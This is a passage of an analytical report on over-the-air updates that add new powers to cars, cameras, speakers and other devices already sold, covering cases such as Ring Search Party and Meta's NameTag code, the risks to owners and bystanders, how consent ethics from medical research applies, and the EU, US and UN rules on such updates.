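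Some owners objected at the launch, according to T3's *Ring cancels partnership with Flock after backlash*. The larger reaction came in February 2026, after Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl, which nearly 125 million people watched. Ring meant the ad to show a rescued pet, but many viewers saw a surveillance network. Within days Ring ended a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which sells surveillance technology to the police, citing the time and resources the integration would need. Search Party was unrelated to Flock, as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). Ring kept Search Party, which was already running, and the German broadcaster DW noted that the company's statement did not mention it. Some customers returned their cameras and got refunds by arguing that the Flock deal had changed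 the terms of service, according to BGR's *Ring Cancels Flock Safety Partnership Following Public Boycott*.

Another Ring function, Familiar Faces, can save the facial biometrics of anyone who comes into the camera's view. *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reported a class action over the function in June. By September, Amazon and Ring were asking the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the plaintiffs had not shown that the cameras had processed their faces (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). A visitor would find this hard to show because the camera and app belong to someone else, and even a clear notice to the owner may not reach the visitor.

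Meta's smart glasses work with a phone app, Meta AI, which was on more than 50 million phones. On 4 June 2026, the technology magazine WIRED reported that the app contained code for an unreleased face-recognition system, which Meta called NameTag internally. Meta had been adding the main components since January. Horne (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, wrote that the function did not appear to be switched on.

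The code was still well advanced. It included three AI models to detect a face, crop the image and turn it into a biometric signature, which the app would then compare with a database on the phone. It also included an alert reading "Person recognised" and a folder for faces the system had failed to identify. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, first declined to discuss how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". That was true only in the sense that nobody could use it yet. EFF verified the findings by static analysis, which examines code without running it.

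Meta removed nearly all of the code on 5 June, the day after the report, and did not answer when WIRED asked why. Stone later called the project "purely exploratory". It may have been, but The New York Times had reported in February that Meta was considering a launch in 2026, and that an internal memo had discussed releasing the function in a "dynamic political environment" while privacy advocates were busy with other issues. Outsiders could find the function before it worked because Meta had put the code on people's phones rather than on its own servers.

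### Updates that borrowed the owner's connection or screen

Amazon Sidewalk gave Echo and Ring devices a new function but no new ability to make decisions on their own. It is a network in which each participating device shares a little of its owner's internet connection with nearby devices, such as a neighbour's doorbell or a Tile tag attached to lost keys. gHacks reports limits of 80 kilobits per second for each device and 500 megabytes a month for each account. Amazon enabled Sidewalk by default in the United States on 8 June 2021.

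Engadget reported that Amazon wrote to customers before the Sidewalk network existed, and that they could opt out in the Alexa app before it went live. Even so, *Amazon activates internet-sharing service 'Sidewalk'* (Messer and Haffner, 2021) called it "a little-known feature embedded inside Amazon devices", which suggests that many owners had missed the message and that Amazon had used something like a feature flag. Amazon still launched the network after a State of Connecticut press release warned residents that their devices would join automatically.

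LG's case is the furthest from the subject, because the update let its televisions do almost nothing new by themselves. In December 2025 owners found that an update to webOS, the television's operating system, had added a tile for Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to the home screen, and that they couldn't delete it. The tile was only a shortcut to a web page and mainly served to promote another company's product. LG had announced in January that it planned to bring Copilot to its televisions, but Stuff complained that owners had heard nothing about when it would arrive. A Reddit post about the tile drew more than 35,000 upvotes, according to Tom's Hardware. LG soon promised an option to remove the tile but gave no date, according to MobileSyrup's *LG walks back unremovable Microsoft Copilot on TVs* (2025).

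### What predicted a reversal

Google turned off the sound detection, Meta removed its code and LG promised a way to delete the tile. The other makers kept what they had added. Companies seldom describe how they delivered a change, so some of the delivery methods in this table are inferences.

| Update | Route | Default | How people found out | What the maker did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Mostly server-side | On for Prime members | Email and a message on the device | Kept it; owners could go back |
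| DJI flight zones | New code and map data | Warnings replaced locks | DJI's announcement | Kept it |
| Nest Secure assistant | New software for a microphone already inside | Off | Google's announcement | Kept it; corrected the specifications |
| Google sound detection | Faulty update | On by mistake | Unexpected phone alerts | Turned it off |
| Ring Search Party | Probably server-side | On | Ring's announcement, then its advertisement | Kept it; ended the Flock partnership |
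| Meta NameTag | New code, left inactive | Off | Journalists read the code | Removed the code |
| Amazon Sidewalk | Probably a feature flag | On | Email, then press reports | Kept it |
| LG Copilot tile | New code, linking to a website | On, with no way to delete it | Owners saw it on their screens | Promised a delete option |

How a change came to light is a better guide to whether it survived than the size of the outcry. Google, Meta and LG backed down over changes that customers or journalists had discovered. Amazon, DJI and Ring had announced their changes, as had Google with the Nest assistant, and all of these survived. Ring kept Search Party running despite probably the loudest reaction of all, while Google corrected its speakers after some posts on Reddit.

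Discovery may not have caused Google, Meta and LG to retreat, because each also had little to lose by doing so. Google had been giving away a paid service by accident, Meta had no product on sale that depended on NameTag, and LG only had to let people delete a shortcut. A company that announces a function has usually decided that it wants the function and prepared its answer to critics.

Sidewalk and Search Party depended especially heavily on being switched on by default, because a shared network needs many participating devices and a search for a dog needs many cameras. If Amazon and Ring had asked each owner to opt in, most would probably never have got round to it, and neither function would have worked well. Makers of such functions have a strong reason to keep them on by default even when many owners dislike it.

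An off switch may help companies keep the functions they add after a sale. Amazon could tell people who disliked Sidewalk or Alexa+ how to leave, and those who left had one less reason to keep complaining. LG could not do the same until it promised to let owners delete the tile, which addressed the complaint but left the tile in place for everyone who did nothing.

All eight of these cases made the news, so they leave out changes that nobody noticed and any that a maker quietly withdrew. Most concern privacy or annoyance. Tesla restricted Autosteer after owners filmed themselves misusing it on public roads, but Amazon has not yet faced a comparable problem with Alexa+. If Alexa+ started booking repairs that nobody wanted, Amazon might well respond faster than it did to complaints about the voice.

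## Why is a new power riskier when it arrives in a device already in use?

Much of the harm that follows an update comes from the new function itself, and would also have occurred if the function had been sold in a new device. Comparing two identical devices, one bought with the function and one that gained it later, helps show what the update adds to the risk.

### What the owner still believes

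People decide how closely to watch a machine based on what they think it does. An update changes the machine at once, but the owner's understanding changes only when they hear about the update or the machine does something unexpected. Until then, a driver who has always braked for red lights may press the accelerator just as the car begins to stop itself.

Owners' ideas of what their devices can do are often wrong even without updates. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. They included only models that a Consumer Reports catalogue listed as coming with both adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance, so anyone who said their car lacked one of these was very probably mistaken. Of the owners surveyed, 17.1% were mistaken about cruise control and 29.4%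 about lane keeping. Many of the mistaken owners were confident. Owners who were confident and right mostly said they had used the function, and they mentioned a dealer's explanation more often than those who were confident and wrong.

All of these cars had the functions from the first day. When a function arrives by update, there is usually no dealer to explain it, so owners are probably even less aware of it, though Mohammad and colleagues did not study updates. Their respondents came from an online panel and may be more comfortable with technology than most drivers. People who drive second-hand, rented or shared cars often miss the first explanation, and they won't see release notes sent to the owner's phone.

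Not knowing about a function does little harm if it stays off until somebody switches it on, but overestimating what a function can do is more dangerous. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) that 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three are driver-assistance systems. An update that makes such a system smoother without changing the driver's duty to supervise could easily raise these figures.

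The most direct evidence on updates is Kim (2024), *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, a University of Iowa doctoral dissertation on how well drivers understand advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) that have changed. Drivers who had tried a new collision-warning system were more confident that they understood it, but did not understand it better. With a system that helps to control the car, drivers who had tried it did understand it better, though they weren't necessarily more confident. Features that the old and new systems shared helped drivers understand the new one, but differences made it harder, so experience with the old version can hinder understanding. People who buy a different car have this problem too, but they know that the car is different, while drivers whose car has been updated may not realize that it has changed.

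Drivers learn from use, but slowly. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models of ADAS Technology* found that new owners' understanding had improved only partially after six months. Their scores fell between the strong and weak benchmarks from an earlier study, and in the combined data, drivers with better understanding tended to drive better. Tesla changed Autopilot's limits less than three months after launching it, so some drivers were probably still learning the first version when the second arrived.

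Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, in *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, suggest a way to tell which updates drivers need to be taught about. They draw the driver-assistance system as a network of connected parts, including the driver, and measure the strength of the connections. A large change in the network would be a sign that drivers need teaching.

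### Whether people notice a new model

A new AI model may be harder to notice than a new driving function, because nothing on the screen has to change. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025; first circulated in 2023) tested whether people could tell when a model had changed. In the study, 252 people used face-recognition software to find matches for portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the site picked at random between a Microsoft model from 2017 and one from 2021. From the second search on, people had to say whether the model had changed since the previous search.

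The older model returned 378 candidates on average and the newer one 20. The site showed people the counts for both searches when it asked them to compare, but they were right only 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. They said the model had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and in about 62% of the cases where it hadn't, so their answers were no use for detecting a change.

But they behaved differently with the newer model. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search, and the odds that they would declare a match in any one comparison were 46% higher. They also rated the newer model as more accurate, so they had some sense of its quality without realising that it was a different model. The change did no harm in this experiment. About 81% of declared matches were correct with either model, and people found slightly more of the true matches with the newer one (63% against 56%).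 But the experiment shows that people can change how they use a system without knowing that the system has changed.

An owner who has used an assistant for a year might do better than these participants, who were new to the software and saw a different photograph in nearly every search. Both models are also old, and neither acted on its own.

Mohanty and colleagues then followed ten experienced users of a real photo-identification site for two weeks. They told them a new model was available and let them switch between it and the old one, but didn't say how it differed. The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They also came up with conflicting theories about how the models worked, and some thought the old one was slower, although retrieval took the same time with both. A notice that mentions only "a new model" may leave people guessing similarly.

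Qin and colleagues had trouble telling two companies' models apart, which suggests that a short formal test can also miss a change. There is still little evidence on whether owners notice when an AI agent in their home becomes more capable.

### Precautions that assumed the old device

A device's safety also depends on decisions people made about it, such as where to put it, who may use it and how to insure it. People based those decisions on what the device could do at the time, and updating the device doesn't revise them. Suppose a family has a household robot that can't open doors, and keeps bleach in a closed cupboard. If an update teaches the robot to open doors, the cupboard may no longer protect the toddler who follows the robot around, even though nobody in the house has done anything differently.

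Some institutions plan a machine and the precautions for using it together. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a 2012 US Department of Defense directive that requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons while the military establishes the training, doctrine and tactics for using them. A weapon that later gained a new function would need at least some of this work done again. Households have no comparable procedure, and most people don't reconsider where they put a speaker each time its software changes.

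The evidence is weaker for consumer devices. Mueller raised this kind of objection to texting in Teslas, because the safety assessments had assumed a driver who was watching the road. Owners of Google's Nest Guard chose where to put the keypad without knowing that it contained a microphone. Insurers could make a similar mistake, because they set premiums partly from past claims, which came from cars running older software. If an update makes crashes more common, the insurer may not find out until the claims arrive. This reasoning seems sound, but figures on how often updates have made a precaution useless would make it much more persuasive.

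### One mistake in every device

A driver's bad habit endangers the people near one car, but a fault in an update reaches every car that installs it, so the speed of the rollout matters.

Suppose a new driving function makes a dangerous error once every million miles on average. If the maker tests it for a million miles, there is still a 37% chance that the error never appears. The maker then sends the function to a million cars that each drive 30 miles a day. Together they cover 30 million miles a day, so they make about 30 dangerous errors a day from the start. If the maker takes two weeks to understand the problem and withdraw the function, the cars will have made about 420 errors.

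Now suppose the maker puts the same function only into new cars and sells 2,000 of them a day. The first error would come after five or six days on average. Two weeks later, there would have been about a dozen errors in total. The function is equally faulty in both cases, but gradual sales give the maker time to learn from the first few errors.

Real failures have spread this way. Mohanty and colleagues mention the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty update to security software briefly disrupted organisations around the world. The update gave the computers no new powers, but the incident shows how widely one mistake can spread. Mohanty and colleagues also describe a Tesla that swerved towards the median of a highway after an update to its Full Self-Driving software in September 2023. Several other drivers reported similar problems. This case is weaker evidence because the drivers'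 reports don't establish a shared cause.

The calculation overstates the usual danger, because a maker can send an update to a small group first and many faults affect only some models or occur only on some roads. But when every device has the same fault, the number of accidents depends on how quickly the function spreads as well as how faulty it is.

### People who never agreed

An update can give a device a new power without warning bystanders. A new kind of machine usually looks new, so people can be careful around it or complain about it, but a doorbell camera that starts to recognise faces looks the same as it did the day before. Bystanders have no say in the update, though this is not specific to updates, since they also have no say when a neighbour buys a new car or drone.

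The objection is stronger for people who did agree to the device, because they agreed to particular abilities. A flatmate may have accepted a speaker that played music, a landlord may have allowed a camera that recorded only when somebody rang, and a passenger may be happy to ride with a friend who always does the driving. The owner may get a message when these abilities change, but the others usually won't, and they may go on assuming that the device does only what they agreed to.

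Nobody seems to have measured how much harm these updates cause. The cases of DJI's flight locks and Ring's face recognition show that updates can shift risks onto people outside the household, but not how often those risks lead to injuries or losses.

### Who controls the update channel

Whoever controls a device's updates can make it do nearly anything its hardware allows. Control of a speaker that only plays music is worth little beyond the chance to listen in. If the speaker can later unlock the front door and pay for things, the key used to sign its updates also gives access to the house and the bank account. The owner never decided to hand over this extra power, which grew with each new function, and an attacker who steals the key gets it too.

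Companies already use over-the-air updates to control what customers can do with hardware they already have. Walford (2026), in *NY Unlocks & Bans Added Subscription Fees for Pre-Installed Builtin Heated Seats*, gives the example of Mercedes-Benz, which has offered a paid software unlock that makes some of its electric cars accelerate faster. A maker that can turn a function on remotely can usually turn it off too.

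Control over more capable devices is worth more, almost by definition. It is much less clear how likely anyone is to abuse that control, and the documented cases mostly concern ordinary commercial decisions rather than a hostile takeover of a whole fleet. But a takeover would do so much damage that even a small chance of one matters, especially for cars and robots.

### Hardware now, functions later

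Makers have a financial reason to keep adding functions after the sale. Building every car with the same equipment can be cheaper than building many versions, and software can then unlock the equipment for customers who pay. Each unlock costs the maker little and brings in money from a car it has already sold. Walford mentions BMW's 2022 plan, since dropped, to charge a subscription for heated seats in some markets, and Toyota's subscription for remote starting. Stumpf writes in *New York Says 'Enough Is Enough' To In-Car Subscriptions* that the industry sees subscriptions as the future and that consumers may disagree.

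On 23 November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that stops makers and dealers from offering subscriptions for certain built-in car functions. According to Padeanu, in *New York Bans Car Subscriptions For Features Your Car Already Has*, the ban applies if the function uses hardware that was in the car when the customer bought or leased it, and if it keeps working after activation without further cost or support from the maker or anyone else. Heated seats are the obvious example. Violations carry a penalty of up to $250 per point of sale. The law takes effect 90 days after signing, which is 21 February 2027 according to *New York bars subscription fees for some built-in car features* (2026), although the governor's announcement gave 27 February.

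The governor's office also named hands-free driving among the functions that the law was meant to free from fees, but the law appears to allow fees for it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in March, exempted "software-dependent driver assistance or driver automation features", and the enacted law keeps that exemption. Jalopnik's *New York Wants To Make Annoying Car Subscriptions A Thing Of The Past* noted the same exemption in an earlier bill, which was vetoed, and pointed out that Tesla's Full Self-Driving and General Motors' Super Cruise also use hardware already in many cars.

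Makers may find other ways around the law. The signed version, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9348A* (2026), defines a subscription as a recurring payment, so a single fee to unlock heated seats is probably still legal. The Auto Wire's *New York moves to limit in-car subscription fees* reported that critics feared makers would redesign simple functions to need a data connection, since the law exempts connected services.

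The dispute in New York is about paying twice for the same hardware, and has little to do with safety or consent. It was reasonable for lawmakers to treat driving software differently, because makers have to keep maintaining it. But the law now stops makers from renting out a seat heater in New York while still letting them rent out a function that steers the car. If anything, this makes driving functions a more attractive source of revenue after the sale.

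One advantage of a subscription is that owners generally know what they are paying for. A company is more tempted to say nothing about a new power when the money comes from somewhere else, such as advertising. Free trials fall in between, because the driver gets the new power before deciding whether it is worth having.

### The case for updating anyway

None of this is a good argument for devices that never change, because a device that can't be updated keeps every fault it was sold with. Owners who refuse updates can also cause harm. Mohanty and colleagues cite earlier research in which many people kept running outdated software because they feared disruption, which left them with more security holes.

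According to the same research, people avoid updates that they expect to interfere with their work or remove features they like, and many turn off automatic updates after a bad experience. A maker that sends an unwanted function along with a security fix may therefore find it harder to deliver the next fix. New York's law treats repairs separately, barring makers from charging for updates that correct safety defects if federal rules require a free remedy.

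Of the objections to updating, the risk of fleet-wide mistakes is the easiest to answer, because a correction can spread as fast as the mistake did. If a new function does prevent crashes, withholding it from older cars also leads to deaths. Manufacturers therefore have reason to release new functions carefully rather than withhold them.

An owner can accept every repair and still object to a new power. Even when the new power is useful, such as better emergency braking, the owner needs to know about it, because their beliefs about the device and the precautions they take may be out of date. Whether bystanders would welcome the change depends on the update. Most pedestrians would welcome a car that brakes for them more reliably, but the crew of a firefighting aircraft has less reason to welcome a drone without flight locks.

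The concern about control still applies in full. If a device needs updates to stay safe, someone must keep the ability to change it remotely, and that ability becomes more dangerous as the device becomes more capable.

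## When has the owner agreed to what an update adds?

Most connected devices come with terms that let the maker update them. Whether accepting those terms also means accepting a new power that an update adds depends on what consent requires. Medical ethics has the most developed answer, because doctors and researchers often have to decide whether a patient's or participant's earlier agreement still covers something new they want to do.

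### What makes consent valid

Eyal (2025) writes in *Informed Consent*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person consents to somebody else doing a particular thing "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to a cancer examination has not agreed to whatever else the doctor might think useful. Bioethicists treat consent as valid when the person is informed, chooses voluntarily and is capable of making the decision. They usually want consent to be specific as well, and disapprove of patients giving a doctor blanket permission. For invasive procedures, the patient must also be able to withdraw consent after giving it.

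Many philosophers think consent is informed only if the person understands the main facts. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue instead that disclosure is mainly meant to stop whoever is asking for consent from controlling the decision by manipulating information, which they regard as a form of fraud. On their view, consent can be valid even if the person hasn't understood everything the other side was obliged to disclose. An owner who presses "accept" without reading a clear notice has then consented, but one who was told only about "improvements" has not. This seems about right as an account of what makers owe their customers. It doesn't make the device safe, though, because a driver who accepts the notice without reading it still doesn't know how to supervise the car.

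An update sent after delivery changes something that now belongs to somebody else and is often in their home, so it is reasonable for the owner to keep some control. The conditions for medical consent would be too demanding if an update were just a late part of the sale, but that comparison is weak once the owner has the device. Eyal notes that people who have agreed to sell a car can't take back their consent, and that in most commercial transactions the law doesn't make sellers disclose everything relevant or check that the buyer has understood it.

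The medical standard isn't uniform either. Eyal describes the need for consent as greater when an intervention is risky, has large effects or is controversial, and when the person carrying it out has a conflict of interest and little supervision. On this scale, a new alarm tone needs no separate consent, but the need is considerable for a function that steers a car or spends money, particularly if the maker profits from its use.

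### When researchers have to ask again

Long-running medical studies have nearly the same problem as device makers, because people sign up once and the project then changes for years. The good clinical practice guideline from ICH, an international body that harmonises rules for testing medicines, requires researchers to tell trial participants in good time about anything new that may affect their willingness to continue. Researchers must also assess whether to ask for consent again, and if they do, the documents must clearly identify what is new. In *Informed consent*, a set of slides on the European Medicines Agency's website, Houyez recommends covering only the change and keeping it to one page.

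US federal research rules, published online in the eCFR, allow a kind of blanket agreement called broad consent to replace ordinary consent, but only for storing and reusing identifiable data and biological samples. Researchers can't rely on it to do something new to the participants themselves. They must also describe the types of research fully enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit them.

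Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015), in *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, reviewed policies and studies on asking participants for consent again in long-running research projects and biobanks, which store tissue and other samples. They found little agreement on what should trigger a new request. Minor changes that add no risk generally don't require one, but major changes to the study plan may, as may research on an unrelated condition, controversial topics and the addition of genetic research. Commentators worry about genetic research partly because it can affect relatives who never consented, much as a doorbell camera that starts to recognise faces affects visitors.

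People also seem less willing to let an earlier permission cover a new use when that use is further from the original purpose. In *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers*, 58% of respondents were happy for the same researcher to use their DNA again for the same disease without contacting them. This fell to 44% for a different disease, and to 26% for a different disease and a different researcher. Biobank professionals, who benefit from easy reuse but also know best the burden of asking again, are more relaxed. In *Data in question*, a survey of these professionals in Europe, about 60% said that their consent arrangements allowed reuse in many projects without asking again, and about half thought reuse should work this way.

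The closest parallel to an over-the-air update is in *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* (Wong and Hsu, 2026), which proposes treating a change to the AI model in a children's trial as a change to the trial itself. If researchers modified the model, its software version or its training data without prior approval, the ethics board would suspend enrolment, review the change and assess whether participants need to consent again. Wong and Hsu illustrate the procedure with a speech-therapy trial in Taiwan, but nobody has yet tested whether it protects participants better.

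### Does the purchase agreement cover a new power?

The case for fresh consent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agreement covers only what the person could reasonably foresee when making it.
2. A buyer could not reasonably foresee a sharp expansion of the device's powers at the time of purchase.
3. Therefore the purchase agreement does not cover a sharp expansion.

The first premise needs revising because "foresee" is ambiguous. Anybody who buys a Tesla today can predict that the company will add driving functions to it, but predicting this is different from agreeing to it. If prediction were enough, a maker could gain its customers' consent just by ignoring their wishes until they came to expect it. The American rule on broad consent avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable person would expect the agreement to *permit*. If the premise uses that standard instead,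 it seems a sound test for most purchase agreements.

People can also agree to things they know little about, as when they let a financial adviser manage their savings, but such agreements usually come with some protection. The adviser may have a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Wallace and colleagues point out that broad consent relies on governance bodies to decide whether each new use is acceptable. A customer who lets a device maker add whatever it likes often has neither protection.

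Some buyers foresee a function and ask for it before an update adds it. A customer who pays extra for automated driving that the maker hasn't finished yet, for example, can hardly complain when it arrives. But they couldn't have known on which roads it would work, at what speeds, or who would be responsible for a crash. The maker should still explain these things and let the owner choose when to turn the function on, which takes almost no effort. A customer who was promised only a car that "gets better over time" has agreed to much less, because the phrase doesn't describe any particular function.

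The word "sharp" is also a problem because a maker can spread a large change over many small updates. For example, it could raise the top speed for hands-free driving by 2 km/h every month. No single update would surprise anyone, but after two years the limit would be 48 km/h higher. To prevent this, each update has to be compared with what the owner last agreed to, rather than with last month's software.

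It is easier to conclude that a second owner or a tenant hasn't agreed to what an update adds, because neither was party to the original purchase agreement. A second owner at least chooses to buy the device, and could learn what it now does through a new setup process at resale. A tenant is worse off because, if the landlord owns the flat's camera or smart lock, any request for consent probably goes to the landlord, who can't consent on the tenant's behalf to being watched or locked out.

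A maker needs nobody's permission to change its own servers, and it might argue that this covers any server-side update. But the assistant that runs on those servers acts in the customer's home and may spend the customer's money, and only the customer can authorize it to do so.

### When refusing costs the owner a security fix

Some owners will accept a new capability only because refusing the update would leave their device insecure. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, writes that consent isn't binding if somebody extracts it through an unfair bargaining advantage. American research rules require researchers to tell participants that they won't lose any benefits they are otherwise entitled to if they refuse.

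Having no good alternative doesn't always make consent involuntary. Eyal discusses a poor person who can get a life-saving drug only by joining an unpleasant trial. Some philosophers think this person can't consent freely. But a rich patient whose only treatment has terrible side effects has no good alternative either, and nobody thinks doctors should therefore withhold the treatment. One solution is to say that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away.

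This distinction works well for updates. If a maker bundles a needed security fix with a new function, the owner loses an option they should have had, which is to have the device repaired but otherwise unchanged. Owners aren't entitled to new functions, so offering two of them only as a pair takes nothing away.

A maker is harder to judge if it stops fixing an old version because maintaining two is expensive. The expense is real, and fixes for a version with few users may get less testing. As a reasonable compromise, the maker could promise at purchase how long it will fix the device without adding functions. Owners could then refuse new functions during that period and still get security fixes, and they would know that refusing later meant giving up those fixes.

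### Will anyone read the question?

The most practical objection to fresh consent is that people click through requests without reading them. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites a large survey by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch in which 74% of respondents skipped the privacy policies and 97% agreed to them. It also cites brain scans by Anderson and colleagues in which activity in the visual processing centre fell as people saw security warnings repeatedly. *A Generic Information and Consent Framework for the IoT* (2018) quotes guidelines in which Europe's data-protection authorities warn of "click fatigue". Participants in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a study of spoken consent for voice assistants, considered fatigue a major problem and wanted to make fewer decisions.

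This is a strong objection to asking often, but getting fresh consent for sharp expansions wouldn't require many questions. In BMW's December release, probably only the function that stops the car at red lights needs its own question, and most of the cars won't get that function. Anderson and colleagues' work also suggests that attention to warnings recovers after a break and fades less when their appearance changes. Owners are therefore more likely to notice a rare request that looks different from the usual terms of service. Lotus instead asks owners to accept the whole package at once, so they see the same request whatever the update adds.

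Medical studies provide some evidence of how people respond to a rare and specific request. Wallace and colleagues describe an American study of ageing whose researchers asked 1,340 participants for permission to put their data in a federal database. Of these, 86% agreed and 11% declined. The refusals suggest that at least some people considered the question. High agreement alone would be weak evidence of this, since nearly everyone also agrees to privacy policies.

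*Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* reports that 69% of those who answered a follow-up survey thought it very important that the researchers had asked their permission. A notice without a choice was unacceptable to 67%, and an opt-out to 40%. The respondents had all said yes to the request and had a long relationship with the study. A driver who is asked to approve an update when leaving for work is likely to be less patient.

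People can also find a request tiresome and still want it. In a survey of cancer patients that Wallace and colleagues cite, 58% called asking again a waste of time and money, but 51.7% said it would make them feel respected and involved, so some must have held both views. *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* suggests one way to reduce the number of requests. Participants interviewed for it liked the idea of a menu at the start where they could say what they would and wouldn't allow. A car owner could similarly accept all future parking functions at setup but ask to be told about any function that steers the car at high speed.

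Researchers lose more by asking for consent again than most makers would. Two of the studies in the review lost 13% and 14% of their participants, mainly because people refused or didn't reply. An owner who doesn't reply to a maker remains a customer and keeps a device that works as before.

### What the law gives the owner

Suppose a maker sells a home assistant in the European Union and later sends an update that lets the device hire and pay tradespeople. Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), governs changes to a digital service beyond those needed to keep it in line with the contract and the law. The maker may make such a change if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason for it, the customer pays nothing extra, and the maker explains the change clearly.

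Customers have stronger rights if the change harms their access to the service or their use of it in more than a minor way. The maker must then tell them reasonably in advance, in a form they can keep, and they can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. They can't end it this way if the maker lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still conforms. The article therefore always requires notice, but the maker decides whether customers can refuse the change and keep the service.

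The maker could argue that an update letting an assistant hire a plumber harms nobody's use, because the assistant can do more than before. An owner might reply that having to watch what the assistant spends is a harm. If the maker is right, Article 19 doesn't require it to give notice in advance. The article does require the contract to allow the change, but a blanket clause agreed at purchase meets that requirement. Under Article 22, however, a term that removes these protections does not bind consumers in the European Union if they agreed to it before the maker told them about the change.

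This may be of little help to people who buy physical devices, because the directive fits apps and online services best. Software sold as part of a car or speaker generally falls under a separate directive on the sale of goods.

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to provide new security updates separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible". According to the preamble, this is so that users don't have to install new functions just to get the latest fixes. For products put on the market before that date, the rule will apply only after a substantial modification. The Act covers smart speakers, door locks and security cameras but excludes vehicles that fall under the EU's general vehicle safety regulation.

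Separate delivery helps only if the owner can decline the functionality update. The Act's essential requirements include an easy way to opt out of automatic security updates, but no comparable opt-out for updates that add functions. The preamble also lets makers of software products limit security updates to the latest version in some circumstances, if users can move to it for free and without paying to adapt their equipment. An owner who declines the latest version because of what it adds could therefore lose the security fixes too.

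The Act requires products to protect programs and settings against any modification "not authorised by the user". This would be a powerful consent rule if it applied to the maker's own updates, but it appears among measures against tampering, and a maker would presumably argue that the owner authorised updates at setup.

EU data-protection law comes closer to requiring specific agreement, but only for personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that wants to use data for a new purpose must tell people first. The new purpose must also be compatible with the original one, unless the person consents or a law allows the use. If a company relies on consent, people can withdraw it at any time. But *A Generic Information and Consent Framework for the IoT* points out that a company may have another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests or the need to carry out a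 contract. The maker of the home assistant could say that it needs the customer's address and card details for the repair they wanted. And a robot that learns to open doors with the camera data it already uses may not raise a new data-protection question.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Its staff blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) warned companies against loosening their data practices and telling customers only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms. The post gave two examples, which Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) identifies as the FTC's settlements with Gateway Learning in 2004 and the genetic testing company 1Health.io in 2023. In each case, the FTC alleged that the company had changed its privacy policy to allow more sharing of data it had already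 collected, without notifying customers or getting their consent.

The FTC could perhaps extend this reasoning from data to devices. If a maker promised that a speaker would never buy anything without a spoken confirmation and then quietly dropped the confirmation, that would look much like breaking a privacy policy. But the approach works only against makers that promised something definite, so vague promises would be safer. The FTC also seems unlikely to try it soon. According to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, the agency's leaders said they had moved away from novel theories of unfairness and deception in favour of more established ones.

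None of these four sets of rules requires the owner to agree to greater autonomy as such. Their requirements depend on whether the change harms the customer's use, repairs a security hole, involves personal data or breaks a promise. If a maker taught a household robot to open doors, described the change accurately in the release notes, charged nothing and collected no new data, it would probably comply with all four without asking anyone in the house.

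## How do UN and EU vehicle rules check an update that adds a function?

In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's approval for a vehicle's design, so a public body may examine a new driving function even when nobody asks the owner about it. The main rule on updates is UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 22 January 2021. It covers cars, lorries, trailers and some farm vehicles, if they permit software updates.

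Regulation 156 mostly covers how makers manage updates. Other UN regulations, such as Regulation 79 for steering and Regulation 171 for driver assistance, set requirements for the functions themselves. The maker assesses each update first and needs to go to the authority only if the update affects an approval.

### The maker's own assessment

A maker needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for assessing, recording and delivering updates, before it can get a vehicle type approved under Regulation 156. An approval authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can check again at any time and withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. According to Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, which reproduces the English text, existing vehicle approvals stay valid even if the certificate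 expires.

Paragraph 7.1.1.9 is the most important provision for new functions. It requires the maker to have a process for assessing whether an update will "add, alter or enable any functions" that were missing or switched off when the authority approved the vehicle. The word "enable" seems to cover feature flags, which turn on code already in the car. The maker must consider whether the approval file needs new entries, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the change affects the vehicle's approval.

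Paragraph 7.1.1.10 adds a comparison with the vehicle as it was at registration. This is a good way to catch a large change that a maker spreads over many small updates, such as monthly increases in the top speed for hands-free driving.

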